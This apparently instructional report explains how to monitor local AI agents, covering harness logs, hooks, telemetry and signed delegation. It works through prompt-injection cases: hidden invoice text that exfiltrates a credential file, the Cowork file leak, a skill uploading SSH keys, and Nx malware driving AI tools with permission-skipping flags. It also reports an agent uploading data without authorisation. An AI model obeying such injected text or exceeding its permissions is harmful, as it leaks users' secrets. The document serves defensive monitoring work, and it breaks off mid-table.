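# Endpoint Observability for AI Agents: From Human Instruction to System Effects

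## How a local agent turns a request into changes on a computer

A local AI agent is a program that runs on someone's laptop or workstation and uses a language model to do work there. The person types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, runs commands, browses the web or operates other programs until the task ends. Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. All three began as tools for programmers, but the same design works for any job a person can do with files and commands. The agent works under the person's account. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it can run any command the person could run.

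In security jargon, an endpoint is a computer that a person works on, as opposed to a server. Endpoint observability means recording what happens on that computer in enough detail that somebody can explain it afterwards. For ordinary software, this mostly means logging which programs ran and what they accessed or changed. Agents make it harder because the explanation for what an agent did usually starts with a sentence that somebody typed, and the operating system handles that sentence only as bytes, which are usually encrypted.

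### The loop

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a language model that does the reasoning, a framework that runs tools, and a control loop that manages prompts, tool calls and the state of the task. Everything except the model is called the harness. Claude Code and the Codex program that a user installs are both harnesses.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness handles a person's request. The harness first builds a prompt containing descriptions of the available tools, the rules about which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from configuration files, the current folder and, last, the person's message. It sends the prompt over the internet to the model, which normally runs on the provider's servers. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this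 command in this folder". The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness carries out the call on the local machine, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, and Bolin notes that a single request could lead to hundreds of calls.

Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building on the same loop, works through a small case. The person types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model's first tool call runs the test suite, and the output shows three failures. Two more calls read the source file and its test file. A fourth edits the source file, a fifth runs the tests again, and the model then writes a closing message. The person had named one file and no commands. (Anthropic counts this as four turns, one for each pass through the loop. For Bolin a turn is the whole journey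 from request to closing message, so this would be one. Anybody who compares logs from the two products has to allow for that.)

The harness checks permissions before running a tool call from the model. In Claude Code's manual mode, it prompts the person for approval before every file edit and shell command. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without prompting the person. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, so a person may see none of the individual calls before they run. When the harness refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as if it were the tool's output and typically tries another way. A tool call in a log therefore shows only that the model requested an action, and confirming that anything ran requires further evidence.

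### From a tool call down to the kernel

The harness is a process, a running program with its own memory, an identifying number and an owner, in this case the person at the keyboard. To run the test suite, the harness starts a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell starts the test program, which may start others. A process that starts another is its parent, and the chain of parents back to the harness is the process lineage.

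These programs can open files and reach the network only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. To do so, a program makes a system call, which the Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* defines as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". On Linux, `execve` runs a program, `openat` opens a file and `connect` opens a network connection. Windows and macOS have equivalent calls. So the action is chosen on a remote server, the harness checks permission, the shell and its child processes turn the command into running programs, and the kernel changes the file.

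One request can lead to many actions, and nobody can list them beforehand. Zheng and colleagues give the example "find and fix the bug in the authentication module", which might become a series of file reads, a run of the compiler and a run of the tests, or something else entirely. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by having Codex check a bibliography for fabricated entries three times, using the same model each time. All three runs passed the task's nine tests, but one started the download tool `curl` 32 times and searched Bing and DuckDuckGo, while the other two did neither. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this unpredictability as a basic property of agents and concludes that checking an agent before it runs is not enough. The unpredictability also rules out the simplest kind of monitoring, in which a company would list the expected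 effects of each request and compare them with the actual effects.

Most large organisations already collect kernel-level data through endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. A White House memorandum to federal agencies (2021) describes EDR as combining continuous monitoring of endpoint data with automated, rules-based response. EDR products log process starts, file writes and network connections, and flag the suspicious ones. Their makers designed them to detect malware and human intruders, whereas an agent is software that the company approved, running under an employee's account and doing things that nobody specified in advance.

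Some tool calls bypass the shell. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard interface through which agents reach external tools and data, such as a ticketing system or a database. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes Uber's agent monitoring system, reports that one online directory listed over 16,800 public MCP servers by 2025. When an MCP server runs on another company's machine, the only activity on the endpoint may be a single network connection, and the records that change are stored elsewhere. Even when MCP tools run locally, Codex's sandbox, which limits what a command may touch, does not cover them. It covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, and Bolin says that MCP tools have to supply their own guardrails.

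### Text that the agent mistakes for an instruction

The person's request, the contents of the files the agent opens and the output of its commands all end up in one prompt. Prompt injection exploits this with text in a file, web page or tool result that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by using queries that keep the visitor's text separate from the command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this fix doesn't work for language models because they only predict the next token and don't distinguish data from instructions. The agency therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Harnesses do attach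 a role to each part of the prompt, so that text from the developer, for example, should count for more than text from the user, but these roles only influence the model and can't guarantee that it will ignore injected instructions.

The attack works on desktops. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the security firm PromptArmor used near-invisible text in a document in a local folder to make Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork leak a user's files.

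An unwanted upload can also happen without an attacker. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent had already retrieved the correct data locally, but it uploaded the data to a public text-sharing site without authorisation because it needed a web address that its browser tool could cite. The upload would look much like theft in a log of network connections.

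### An invented example: the clerk and the invoices

Suppose an accounts clerk has a folder of twelve supplier invoices, all PDFs, and tells a local agent, "Combine these invoices into one spreadsheet." The agent reads the PDFs, and their text goes into the prompt. It installs a software package for handling PDFs and spreadsheets, writes a short script, `combine.py`, and runs it. The script saves `invoices.xlsx`, and the agent reports that the file is ready. We call this example the clean run.

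In the injected run, one invoice contains a paragraph in white text on a white background, with instructions for any software that processes the invoice to "verify" it by sending a file to a specific web address. The file is in the clerk's home folder and contains the password that an upload program uses for the company's bank portal. The model treats the paragraph as part of the job and adds a few lines to its script to send the file. The clerk gets the same spreadsheet and closing message as before.

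| Step | System effects in the clean run | System effects in the injected run |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices | Twelve PDFs opened | The same |
| Install the package | Installer process started, connection to a package site, library files written | The same |
| Write the script | `combine.py` written | The same file name, different contents |
| Run the script | Python process started, PDFs opened again | The same, and the credential file opened |
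| Save the result | `invoices.xlsx` written | The same |
| "Verify" the invoice | None | Connection to an unfamiliar address, data sent |

The command that runs the script is identical in both runs. Company data also leaves the laptop in both runs, because the harness sends the text of the invoices to the model provider as a normal part of the loop. A rule against sending invoice contents to outside servers would therefore stop the clerk from using the agent.

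### The semantic gap

The injected run could produce two records. The harness writes the agent record of prompts, model responses, tool calls and permission decisions. The operating system or a security sensor writes the system record of processes, files and connections.

The agent record holds the clerk's request, the hidden paragraph (as part of a tool result), the text of the script and one command that finished without error. It has no event for the opening of the credential file or for the connection. A careful reader could infer both from the script, but only because the model wrote the script during the session. The record does not contain the text of ready-made code, such as the package the agent installed. Bühler and colleagues built a case like this from a skill, a bundle of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They added one line telling the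 agent to run a script in the bundle. The script uploaded the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other machines. The agent's own log had a single successful tool call, while the system calls showed `curl` opening a private key and then connecting to an outside host. Harmless code can also do more than the log shows. In one of the bibliography runs, a snippet logged as one action connected to a reference database 35 times to look up seven titles.

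The system record, by contrast, would show a Python process, running under the clerk's account, opening the credential file and connecting to an unfamiliar address. It would not contain the clerk's request or the white paragraph, so a reader could not tell from it why a job about invoices had accessed a password.

Zheng and colleagues call this the semantic gap, the distance between what an agent is meant to do, as expressed in language, and what it does to the system. The agent record contains the reasons for an action but not its effects, which appear in the system record without the reasons. Li and colleagues found the same gap at Uber, where EDR tools captured an agent's file writes but not the prompt that led to them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term for a related enforcement problem. A conventional computer has layers, each with its own context. The kernel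 can restrict which folders a browser writes to, while the browser has the context for finer decisions, such as which cookies go to which site. An agent goes from a sentence to a tool call with no such layers in between, so there is no natural place to enforce a rule stated in terms of the request.

System events can reveal some attacks even without the model's instructions, so Zheng and colleagues' description of such events as "meaningless noise" is too strong. Bühler and colleagues tested fixed rules that used only system calls, such as a ban on reading private keys. Codex carried out an injected attack 18 times, and the rules caught 14 of those. The rules raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without an attack. A rule of that kind would probably catch the injected invoice run too.

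In all four misses, the malicious script added an outside address to the settings of Git, the tool programmers use to store and share versions of their code. The change stayed inside the folder where the agent had permission to work, and adding such an address is routine in some tasks and sabotage in others. Bao and colleagues make the same point about `/etc/crontab`, the file that schedules recurring jobs on Linux: whether a write to it is malicious depends on the request behind it. The system record is enough only when an effect would be wrong whatever the request. If the clerk had written "combine these invoices and upload them to the bank portal", opening the credential file and connecting to an outside address would have been part of the job.

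Anyone explaining what happened on the clerk's laptop therefore needs to know three things. The first is whether the instruction came from the clerk, a colleague who set a standing rule for the agent, or a line of white text. The second is what was done, and whether the agent or the clerk did it, since both work under one account. The third is what caused each action, so that the read of the credential file can be traced to a particular model response and from there to the invoice. An investigator needs all three to judge whether the effects matched the request and whether an accounts clerk's role calls for them.

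## What counts as the human instruction

Tracing the credential file read back to its origin requires a fixed starting point. The natural starting point is the human instruction, which is what a person asked the agent to do, including in later turns, and any standing rules the person set.

The instruction is narrower than the person's intent, which is what they wanted to happen. The clerk typed only a request for one spreadsheet, but presumably also wanted correct totals, no duplicate rows and the original PDFs left alone. The agent's plan is the steps the model selects, such as installing a package and writing a script. Its stated reasoning is the text the model produces to explain those choices.

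Only the instruction reaches the computer exactly as the person produced it, so the harness can save it verbatim. Nobody types out their whole intent, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that nobody could, because new sub-goals come up while the agent works. In its example, an agent is about to delete all the `.tmp` files in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how that user works, which the request may not mention.

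The model produces the plan and the reasoning. A harness can save what the model writes about them, but that text is the model's own account, and the model may depart from its plan or never write one down. Monitoring tools often don't receive even that text. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the guide to exporting Claude Code's logs, Claude Code omits the model's thinking from its response events and redacts it from the full copies of requests and responses that a company can choose to collect.

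Harnesses can record the instruction, but they don't always do so by default. When a user submits a prompt, Claude Code exports an event with the time, session, account and prompt length, but it redacts the text unless someone has turned on prompt logging. For the clerk's request, the event would include the length, 44 characters, but not the text.

### Replies, standing rules and scheduled tasks

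Suppose the agent notices that two invoices have the same number and offers to delete one PDF before building the spreadsheet. The clerk types "Yes, go ahead". That reply authorises a deletion only in combination with the agent's offer, so the instruction includes both, even though the model wrote the offer.

A log can easily separate a user's approval from the offer it answers. Claude Code lets a company record prompts while redacting responses, which would leave the approval in the log without the offer. It also gives each prompt an identifier shared by all events until the next prompt, so a search for the identifier of "Yes, go ahead" would miss the offer, which is logged under the previous prompt's identifier.

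Other instructions never appear in the conversation. Programmers put standing rules for agents in plain-text files, usually `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code and `AGENTS.md` for Codex and several other agents. A rule such as "save a copy of every report to the finance drive" would explain a file write that the clerk never mentioned. It counts as an instruction if the clerk or someone with authority over the clerk's work set it. The file alone may not show who did. It could have come with a colleague's shared folder or a project from the internet, and anyone who can write to it, including an attacker, can add a line.

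Claude Code can at least report which instruction files it loaded. It does this through a hook, a script that the harness runs at a set point. A guide from MLOps Community describes a hook called `InstructionsLoaded`, which runs each time Claude Code loads `CLAUDE.md` or a rules file, whether at the start of a session or partway through. The hook for submitted prompts, which Anthropic lists as running once per turn, would miss a file loaded mid-turn. A monitor also has to save the file's contents when the file loads, since someone may edit it before an investigation.

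A scheduled task can run days after the instruction was written. If the clerk wrote "every Friday, combine the new invoices" last week, the agent starts today with nobody at the keyboard, but the human instruction is still the one the clerk wrote last week. An investigator also needs today's start time, because the folder may now contain invoices the clerk hadn't seen when writing the request. Cowork's log may not include the instruction's text. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that scheduled tasks that run in the cloud export only metadata, even when content capture is on. The company would have to recover the wording from the saved task, if it still exists.

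### Instructions that pass through another agent

A main agent, often called an orchestrator, may split a job among several subagents and write each one a brief. The subagent receives the brief where a user's request would normally go, but no person wrote it. The brief is therefore part of the orchestrator's plan, and the human instruction is still the person's original request.

Treating the orchestrator's brief as the instruction would hide a common kind of failure. Suppose the clerk had added "leave out anything marked as disputed" and the brief said only "extract the total from each invoice". The subagent could follow its brief perfectly and still break the clerk's instruction. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Li and Wang on finance-governance tasks, in which the rate at which policy facts weakened rose from 0% in a single agent loop to 85%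 when an orchestrator passed work to subagents, with no attacker involved.

Claude Code marks each request to the model as coming from the main agent, a subagent or a background function. The brief given to a subagent is harder to recover. It is an argument of the tool call that starts the subagent, and the standard tool events cut off any argument longer than 512 characters, even with detailed tool logging on.

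### Prompts issued by a program: the Nx attack

Programs can start agents too. This is often harmless. For example, a programmer might write a script that prompts an agent every night to summarise the day's error messages. The programmer wrote the text and chose to run it, so the instruction is the programmer's. In August 2025, malware started agents in the same way.

Nx is a build tool for programmers, with about six million installs a week according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account. On 26 August, attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, where they stayed for about four hours. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, analysed the code and found that installing the package automatically ran a script, `telemetry.js`, that collected access tokens and SSH keys. The script also looked for three AI command-line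 tools, Anthropic's `claude`, Google's `gemini` and Amazon's `q`, and ran them with a prompt to search the disk for cryptocurrency wallets, keys and similar files and list their locations in `/tmp/inventory.txt`. Each command included a flag, such as `--dangerously-skip-permissions` or `--yolo`, to stop the tool from asking for approval. The script then uploaded what it had collected to a public repository that it created in the victim's GitHub account.

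The AI step usually failed to get data out. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that it succeeded in under a quarter of cases, although over 1,700 users had secrets leaked publicly and roughly half of the victims had at least one of the AI tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, and many other searches failed because of faulty configuration or looked only in Nx's own folder. GitGuardian's *the nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) counted 366 systems where the malware targeted AI tools, of which 95 wrote the requested file. Wiz also found that a later version of the prompt led to refusals when it opened with "You are an authorized penetration testing agent". Anyone can type a claim of authority into a prompt, so the text can't establish who is behind it.

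If a current version of Claude Code ran on such a machine with prompt logging on, it would probably record the malware's text as a `user_prompt` event, alongside the developer's e-mail address and account. With the default settings, the event would show only the length of the text. The malware passed its prompt with the `-p` flag, which starts a non-interactive session. The `app.entrypoint` field could help, because it records how the session was launched and distinguishes `cli` from `sdk-cli`, but Claude Code omits it by default.

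The system record would be more useful here. Kurmi ran one of the malicious versions under monitoring and saw `npm install` start a process for `telemetry.js`, which then started others. An agent whose parent process is an installation script probably didn't get its prompt from someone typing. The developer may not have requested the installation either. Some developers got the malicious package just by opening the editor VS Code, because its Nx Console extension automatically ran the latest version of Nx to check its version number.

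The attacker who wrote the Nx prompt was human, so the definition of a human instruction must also require that the person be entitled to direct the agent, either as its user or as someone whom the user or the company has put in charge of it. The attack differs from ordinary prompt injection because the text arrived as the user's own message. A harness that gives user text more weight than tool results would therefore have given the malware's text that extra weight. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* covers three other incidents in which malicious code came with prompts for a language model.

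### Evidence that a person gave the instruction

The account is the easiest evidence to collect. Claude Code's events include the e-mail address of a signed-in user, and Anthropic notes that exports from its desktop app include the operating system's login name. Both show whose credentials the agent used, and in the Nx attack both would have pointed to the victim. Evidence about the device has the same weakness, because the malware ran on the victim's machine. Claude Code's `user.id` is also not a reliable device identifier, because by default it is a random value that the program saves in a file on its first run, and deleting the file produces a new one.

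An interactive terminal suggests that a person was typing, but the terminal type is not proof either way. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Cowork lists the type as `non-interactive` for the whole product, even though people type requests into it. A program can also send keystrokes to an interactive terminal.

An approval click is better evidence because it connects a person with one action at one time. Claude Code records whether a permission decision came from the user, a hook or the configuration. A click shows that someone accepted the action, but not that they asked for it or even read it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) warn in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* of "prompt fatigue", where people who get too many requests grant them without proper review.

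### Signed delegation

A digital signature could be much stronger evidence. The signer uses a secret key to compute a short value from a text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text.

South and colleagues build their proposal on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one service with an account from another and give apps limited access to their data. An ID token identifies the user and an agent-ID token identifies the agent. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both tokens, states when it expires, and can include a summary of the goal and limits on what the agent may do. An outside service can then see that an agent is acting and for whom. Today agents often log in as the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also proposes replacing this practice with tokens that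 name both the user and the agent.

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes Human Delegation Provenance, a protocol that puts the request itself into a token. The token contains the person's identity, a free-text statement of what they authorised, the session, the times of issue and expiry, and limits such as whether the agent may use the network. Each agent that passes the task on adds a signed entry, and each signature covers everything before it, so nobody without the key can alter an earlier step unnoticed. In the first version, a single key signs all the entries, so they can't independently prove which agent wrote them.

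A harness that required a valid token would have rejected the Nx prompt, as long as the malware couldn't obtain a signature. That is hard to ensure on a laptop, because malware running under the developer's account could use any key left unlocked there. Signing would therefore need a step that malware can't perform, such as touching a physical security key. Dalugoda's security analysis assumes that the key stays safe.

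A valid signature shows whose key authorised which text. It can't show that the agent's later actions follow from that text, and Dalugoda leaves that check to other software. Researchers found the same limit in the Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed documents for purchases by agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) and Louck, Dvir and Stulman's *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) both describe purchases that pass every signature check but don't match what the user wanted.

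It also matters what gets signed. Chen and colleagues had a model extract each requirement from a user's request as a quotation plus a rule that code could check. Trusted code signed the list and later compared the final decision with it. In synthetic tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, signed lists cut the rate of decisions that broke a requirement under attack from 69.4% to 9.0%. The researchers then inserted one hostile line before the signing step:

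| Model | Broken requirements with signed lists, no hostile line | With the hostile line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In every failure under this attack, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. Extra checks before signing stopped all of these fixed-template attacks but also refused 11.1% to 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model.

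The safest text to sign is therefore the person's own words, before any model has summarised them. But ordinary language is vague. South and colleagues point out that "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, and suggest that a model translate the request into precise rules for the user to review. A company could keep both the original wording and the reviewed rules, and have the user sign each.

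Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that only one of 30 deployed agent systems, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a company with mixed systems can't always make every agent in a chain sign. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found little reporting of records protected against tampering.

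### The root of the chain

The root of the chain is the record where a trace from a system effect back to a person should end. The hard cases determine what that record must contain.

| Part | What to keep | What Claude Code's prompt event has by default |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The person's exact words, plus any offer that a short reply accepts | The length |
| Author | The person, with the evidence: account, how the session started, any approval or signature | Account details for a signed-in user |
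| Time | When the person wrote the request and when the agent began | The time of submission |
| Session | An identifier that leads to the earlier turns | A session identifier |
| Standing rules in force | The contents of each rules file as the harness loaded it, and who set them | Nothing |

For the injected invoice run, a complete root would contain the clerk's sentence and no mention of verifying invoices or sending a file anywhere.

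## What the agent records about itself

The harness handles every prompt, model response and tool call between the clerk's sentence and the changes on the laptop. It also has to keep the conversation so that it can send it back to the model. A company can therefore get most of the agent record from the harness, by reading the transcript files it leaves on disk, having it run a logging script at set points, or having it export telemetry to a server.

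### Transcripts on disk

A transcript is the harness's saved copy of a session. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines what transcripts contain by studying OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual Linux machine, performed one action at a time and saved an image of the disk after each. They then compared consecutive images to see which files each action had changed.

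Almost everything was in a hidden folder called `.openclaw` in the user's home directory.

| Location in `.openclaw` | Contents |
|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` and its backups | Current and earlier settings, including the model, message channels and permissions |
| `agents/<agent>/sessions/sessions.json` | An index of sessions |
| `agents/<agent>/sessions/<session>.jsonl` | The conversation, with every tool call and result |
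| Text files in `workspace/` | The agent's persona and rules, and what it has noted about the user |
| `cron/` | Scheduled tasks and a log of each run |
| `subagents/runs.json` | Tasks handed to subagents, often only for a short time |
| `media/inbound/` | Files the user sent |

The session file is the most useful of the agent's logs. It is in JSONL format, so each line is a separate structured record. Each record has an `id` and a `parentId`, which identifies the record it follows, so an investigator can start at a tool call and trace the parents back to the user's message. The tool call contains the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. The result is a separate record that repeats this identifier and adds the output and an error flag. For a shell command, the result may also include the exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. Unlike the tool call alone, an exit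 code is good evidence that the command ran.

Parent identifiers record the order of events but not their causes. In the injected invoice run, the command that runs the malicious script descends from the clerk's message, just as the commands in the clean run do. The white paragraph would appear in a tool result between the message and the command, but nothing in the chain would mark it as the reason for the upload.

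Role labels can also mislead. When OpenClaw starts a subagent, the orchestrator's brief appears in the subagent's transcript with the role `user`. Gruber and Hilgert therefore link each subagent session to the tool call that started it before deciding who wrote a message.

OpenClaw doesn't keep the exact prompt that the model received. The harness assembles the prompt from the conversation and from workspace files that change over time, and its list of the files it included is sometimes missing. An investigator can recover some earlier versions of a file from the transcript, which contains the text of the agent's reads and edits. The transcript doesn't record edits that the user made in another program.

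Claude Code keeps similar files in `~/.claude/projects/`, with a `parentUuid` field in place of `parentId`. Anthropic says the format is internal and can change with any release, so a company that parses these files has to keep its parser up to date. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days.

### Uber's sensor and the gateway alternative

Uber collects transcripts from across the company using a small program, the sensor in its ADR system. According to Li and colleagues, the sensor reads the local databases and JSONL files of the coding agents Cursor, Claude Code and Cline. It assembles the entries into sessions, each containing the user's prompts, the agent's recorded reasoning, and the MCP tool calls with their arguments and results. It also records which MCP servers the user has configured and which Python and JavaScript packages are on the machine, so an analyst can tell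 what the agent could have used.

The sensor runs once an hour, and each run takes 0.182 seconds on average, or less than five seconds a day in total. Uber had it on more than 7,200 machines, which together produced over 10,000 sessions a day. The company keeps the data for 13 months, much longer than Claude Code keeps its own copy.

Uber could instead have used a gateway, a server that intercepts traffic between agents and their models or MCP tools. Li and colleagues concede that a gateway is easier to build, but they rejected it because it requires changes to the harnesses, doesn't work with streaming responses (replies that arrive piece by piece) and captures only part of the context.

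The streaming objection doesn't apply to every gateway, since some pass streamed responses to Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation. The objection about context is stronger, especially for a gateway that handles only MCP traffic. Such a gateway would record that an agent called a tool but not the prompt that led to the call. Li and colleagues suggest adding a field to MCP for the prompt and the reasoning, which harnesses would have to fill in. A gateway in front of the model would capture much more, because the harness sends the model the clerk's request and the text of the invoices. It would still miss anything that stays on the laptop, such as an approval click or the list of installed packages.

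A gateway is faster than an hourly sensor, which can report an upload as much as an hour late. At Uber, many credentials had already left the company by the time an alert appeared. Uber added hooks to Cursor and Claude Code that check prompts for credentials before the harness sends them.

### Hooks

A hook runs while the agent is working, so a company doesn't have to wait for the next scan or parse the harness's private files. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a hook that Elastic, which makes software for storing and searching logs, wrote for its own developers. The hook is a shell script of about 280 lines that Cursor runs on 13 kinds of event, including the start of a session, a file read, a shell command and an MCP call.

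Cursor starts the script for each event and passes it a structured description. Before some actions, such as shell commands and file reads, Cursor also waits for the script to return "allow", "deny" or "ask". Elastic wanted a record without the risk of holding up anyone's work, so the script returns "allow" immediately. It then picks out the useful fields and appends one line to a daily log file. A collection program that Elastic already had on each laptop sends the lines to a central database.

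Elastic's sample line gives the time, user, machine, model and session, and shows that the agent ran in Cursor's command-line version. The event is `beforeShellExecution` and the command is `npm test -- --watch=false`. That command runs whatever the project defines as its tests, and the line would look the same whether they ran one program or fifty.

In about two months, the script logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. The number of separate actions is probably smaller, because one shell command can trigger three hooks, one before it runs, one afterwards and one for any successful tool call. File reads outnumbered shell commands by roughly four to one. Elastic also learned that its staff were using more than 300 MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users.

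Elastic's log leaves out prompts, model responses and file contents, so it can show that an agent ran a command but not what anyone had asked for. Elastic presents the omission partly as a privacy decision, which made the rollout easier to explain to its engineers, and partly as a limit of the events Cursor offers. But Uber's credential check reads prompts in Cursor through a hook, so a company that wanted to log prompts could probably do it the same way.

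Elastic says one database query can find every machine where an agent read a `.pem` file, a common format for private keys. The query searches the file paths in the log, so it finds reads the agent made with its own file tool. If the agent ran a script that opened the key, the log wouldn't contain the key's path, so an empty result wouldn't show that no agent had read the key.

Hooks can also fail to record activity. Cursor loads its hook settings only at startup, so Elastic's deployment tools reported success on machines that collected nothing until someone restarted Cursor. Cursor also splits the hook script's path at spaces, so a script in a folder such as `Application Support` never ran and produced no error. By default, Cursor continues if a hook crashes, and a user with administrator rights can remove the hooks.

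### Telemetry from Claude Code

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for how programs report on their own operation, with software for sending those reports to a server. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* lists three kinds of data that Claude Code can export. Metrics are running totals, such as tokens used. Log events record single occurrences, such as a prompt or a tool result. A trace records one request as a series of timed steps called spans, each carrying the identifier of its parent step.

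Claude Code exports none of this until someone turns it on, and traces, which are still in beta, need an extra setting. Once they are on, each prompt produces a tree of spans:

```text
claude_code.interaction                   one prompt, start to finish
├── claude_code.llm_request               one request to the model
└── claude_code.tool                      one tool call
    ├── claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user  the wait for permission
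    └── claude_code.tool.execution        the tool running
```

A real tree has one model-request span for each pass through the loop and one tool span for each tool call. The permission span records the answer and its source. The execution span records how long the tool ran and whether it succeeded. If a tool call starts a subagent, the subagent's spans sit under that call, so a reader can follow the delegation without finding a second transcript. Claude Code also passes the trace's identifier to shell commands in the `TRACEPARENT` variable, which other programs can use to add their own spans.

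All log events from one prompt share the same `prompt.id`. Filtering on the `prompt.id` of the clerk's request would return the prompt event, the requests to the model, the permission decisions and the tool results. Like a parent identifier, it groups everything that happened while the agent was handling the request, including anything the white paragraph caused.

The key for a single tool call is `tool_use_id`, the call's identifier in the model's response. Claude Code includes it in the tool span, the permission event, the result event and the data it passes to hooks, and the transcript has a matching field. A company that collects telemetry, hook data and transcripts can therefore match the records of a call across all three. Anthropic warns that the transcript format isn't stable, so a new release could break the match with the transcript.

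When a tool call is rejected, Claude Code records a permission event but no result event, so a result event is better evidence that a tool ran than the model's request is. The result event still describes the call as a whole, and for a successful shell command it doesn't list what the command changed. The exception is that, with detailed tool logging on, it includes the identifier and branch of any Git commit the command made.

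### What Claude Code leaves out by default

Even with telemetry on, the default export contains very little of the session's content. Anthropic provides a separate setting for each kind.

| Content | Default export | Setting that adds it |
|---|---|---|
| The person's prompt | Length | `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` |
| The model's reply | Length | `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` |
| Shell commands, file paths and other arguments | Total size | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` |
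| Tool output, including file contents | Size | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT`, in traces only |
| Full requests to the model and its responses | Nothing | `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` |
| The model's thinking | Nothing | None |

If nobody sets the option for replies, it follows the one for prompts. The default export includes the names of built-in tools such as `Read` and `Bash`, which runs shell commands. It replaces the name of any tool from a user-added MCP server with `mcp_tool`, so an analyst would know that the agent had used an outside tool but not which one. Recent versions also add the name of the first program in a shell command, such as `git` or `npm`, to the trace if it is on a fixed list.

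These defaults protect people's work, but they remove most of what an investigator would need, and nobody can add the missing text to the export later. The setting for full requests exports the same content repeatedly, because each request contains the entire conversation so far. A long session would therefore send the same invoices to the company's log server many times. By default, Claude Code cuts each body off at about 60 KB, but it can save complete copies to a local folder instead.

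Claude Code also sends telemetry in batches, every five seconds for events and traces, so the last batch may never arrive if something kills the process. Cowork, which an accounts clerk would be more likely to use, exports its telemetry from inside a virtual machine. If the company restricts that machine's network access without adding the log server to the approved list, the telemetry is lost without an error.

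### Codex and the common conventions

Other harnesses export similar information but arrange it differently. Codex can also send OpenTelemetry data, but export is off by default (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry*). Its main events cover the start of a conversation, requests to the model, user prompts, permission decisions and tool results (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Observability*). Codex redacts the prompt text by default, as Claude Code does, but its tool-result event includes an excerpt of the output. A security team might therefore receive part of a confidential file from Codex without the request that led the agent to open it.

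Codex produces one trace for a whole session, whereas Claude Code starts a new tree with each prompt. Vaughan's list of fields common to every Codex event includes a conversation identifier but no prompt identifier. An analyst with only those fields would have to use time and order to separate the clerk's first request from the second.

The OpenTelemetry project is trying to standardise these records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common names for the steps an agent takes, and related documents cover model requests and MCP. The conventions are still changing. According to a guide from the database company Greptime (2026), they changed in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. In May 2026 their official status was still "Development", and TrueFoundry, which sells tools for running AI systems, gives the same status for the separate repository that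 now holds them.

Claude Code follows the conventions only partly. Its tool span has the standard field `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, which repeats the `tool_use_id`, but most of the other names begin with `claude_code` or are otherwise specific to Claude Code. Its model-request span still identifies the provider with `gen_ai.system`, which version 1.37 of the conventions replaced with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A company that uses several harnesses can send all their data to one server, but for now it has to translate between their naming schemes before it can search for the same action across all of them.

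### The injected invoice run in each record

Suppose the clerk's agent was a harness that kept a full transcript, had a hook script like Elastic's and exported telemetry with Claude Code's default settings. The injected run would leave these traces:

| Step | Transcript | Hook log | Default telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request | Full text | Nothing | Length, 44 characters |
| Read the invoices | File paths and text, including the white paragraph | File paths | Twelve `Read` calls with sizes |
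| Install the package | Command and output | Command | One `Bash` call |
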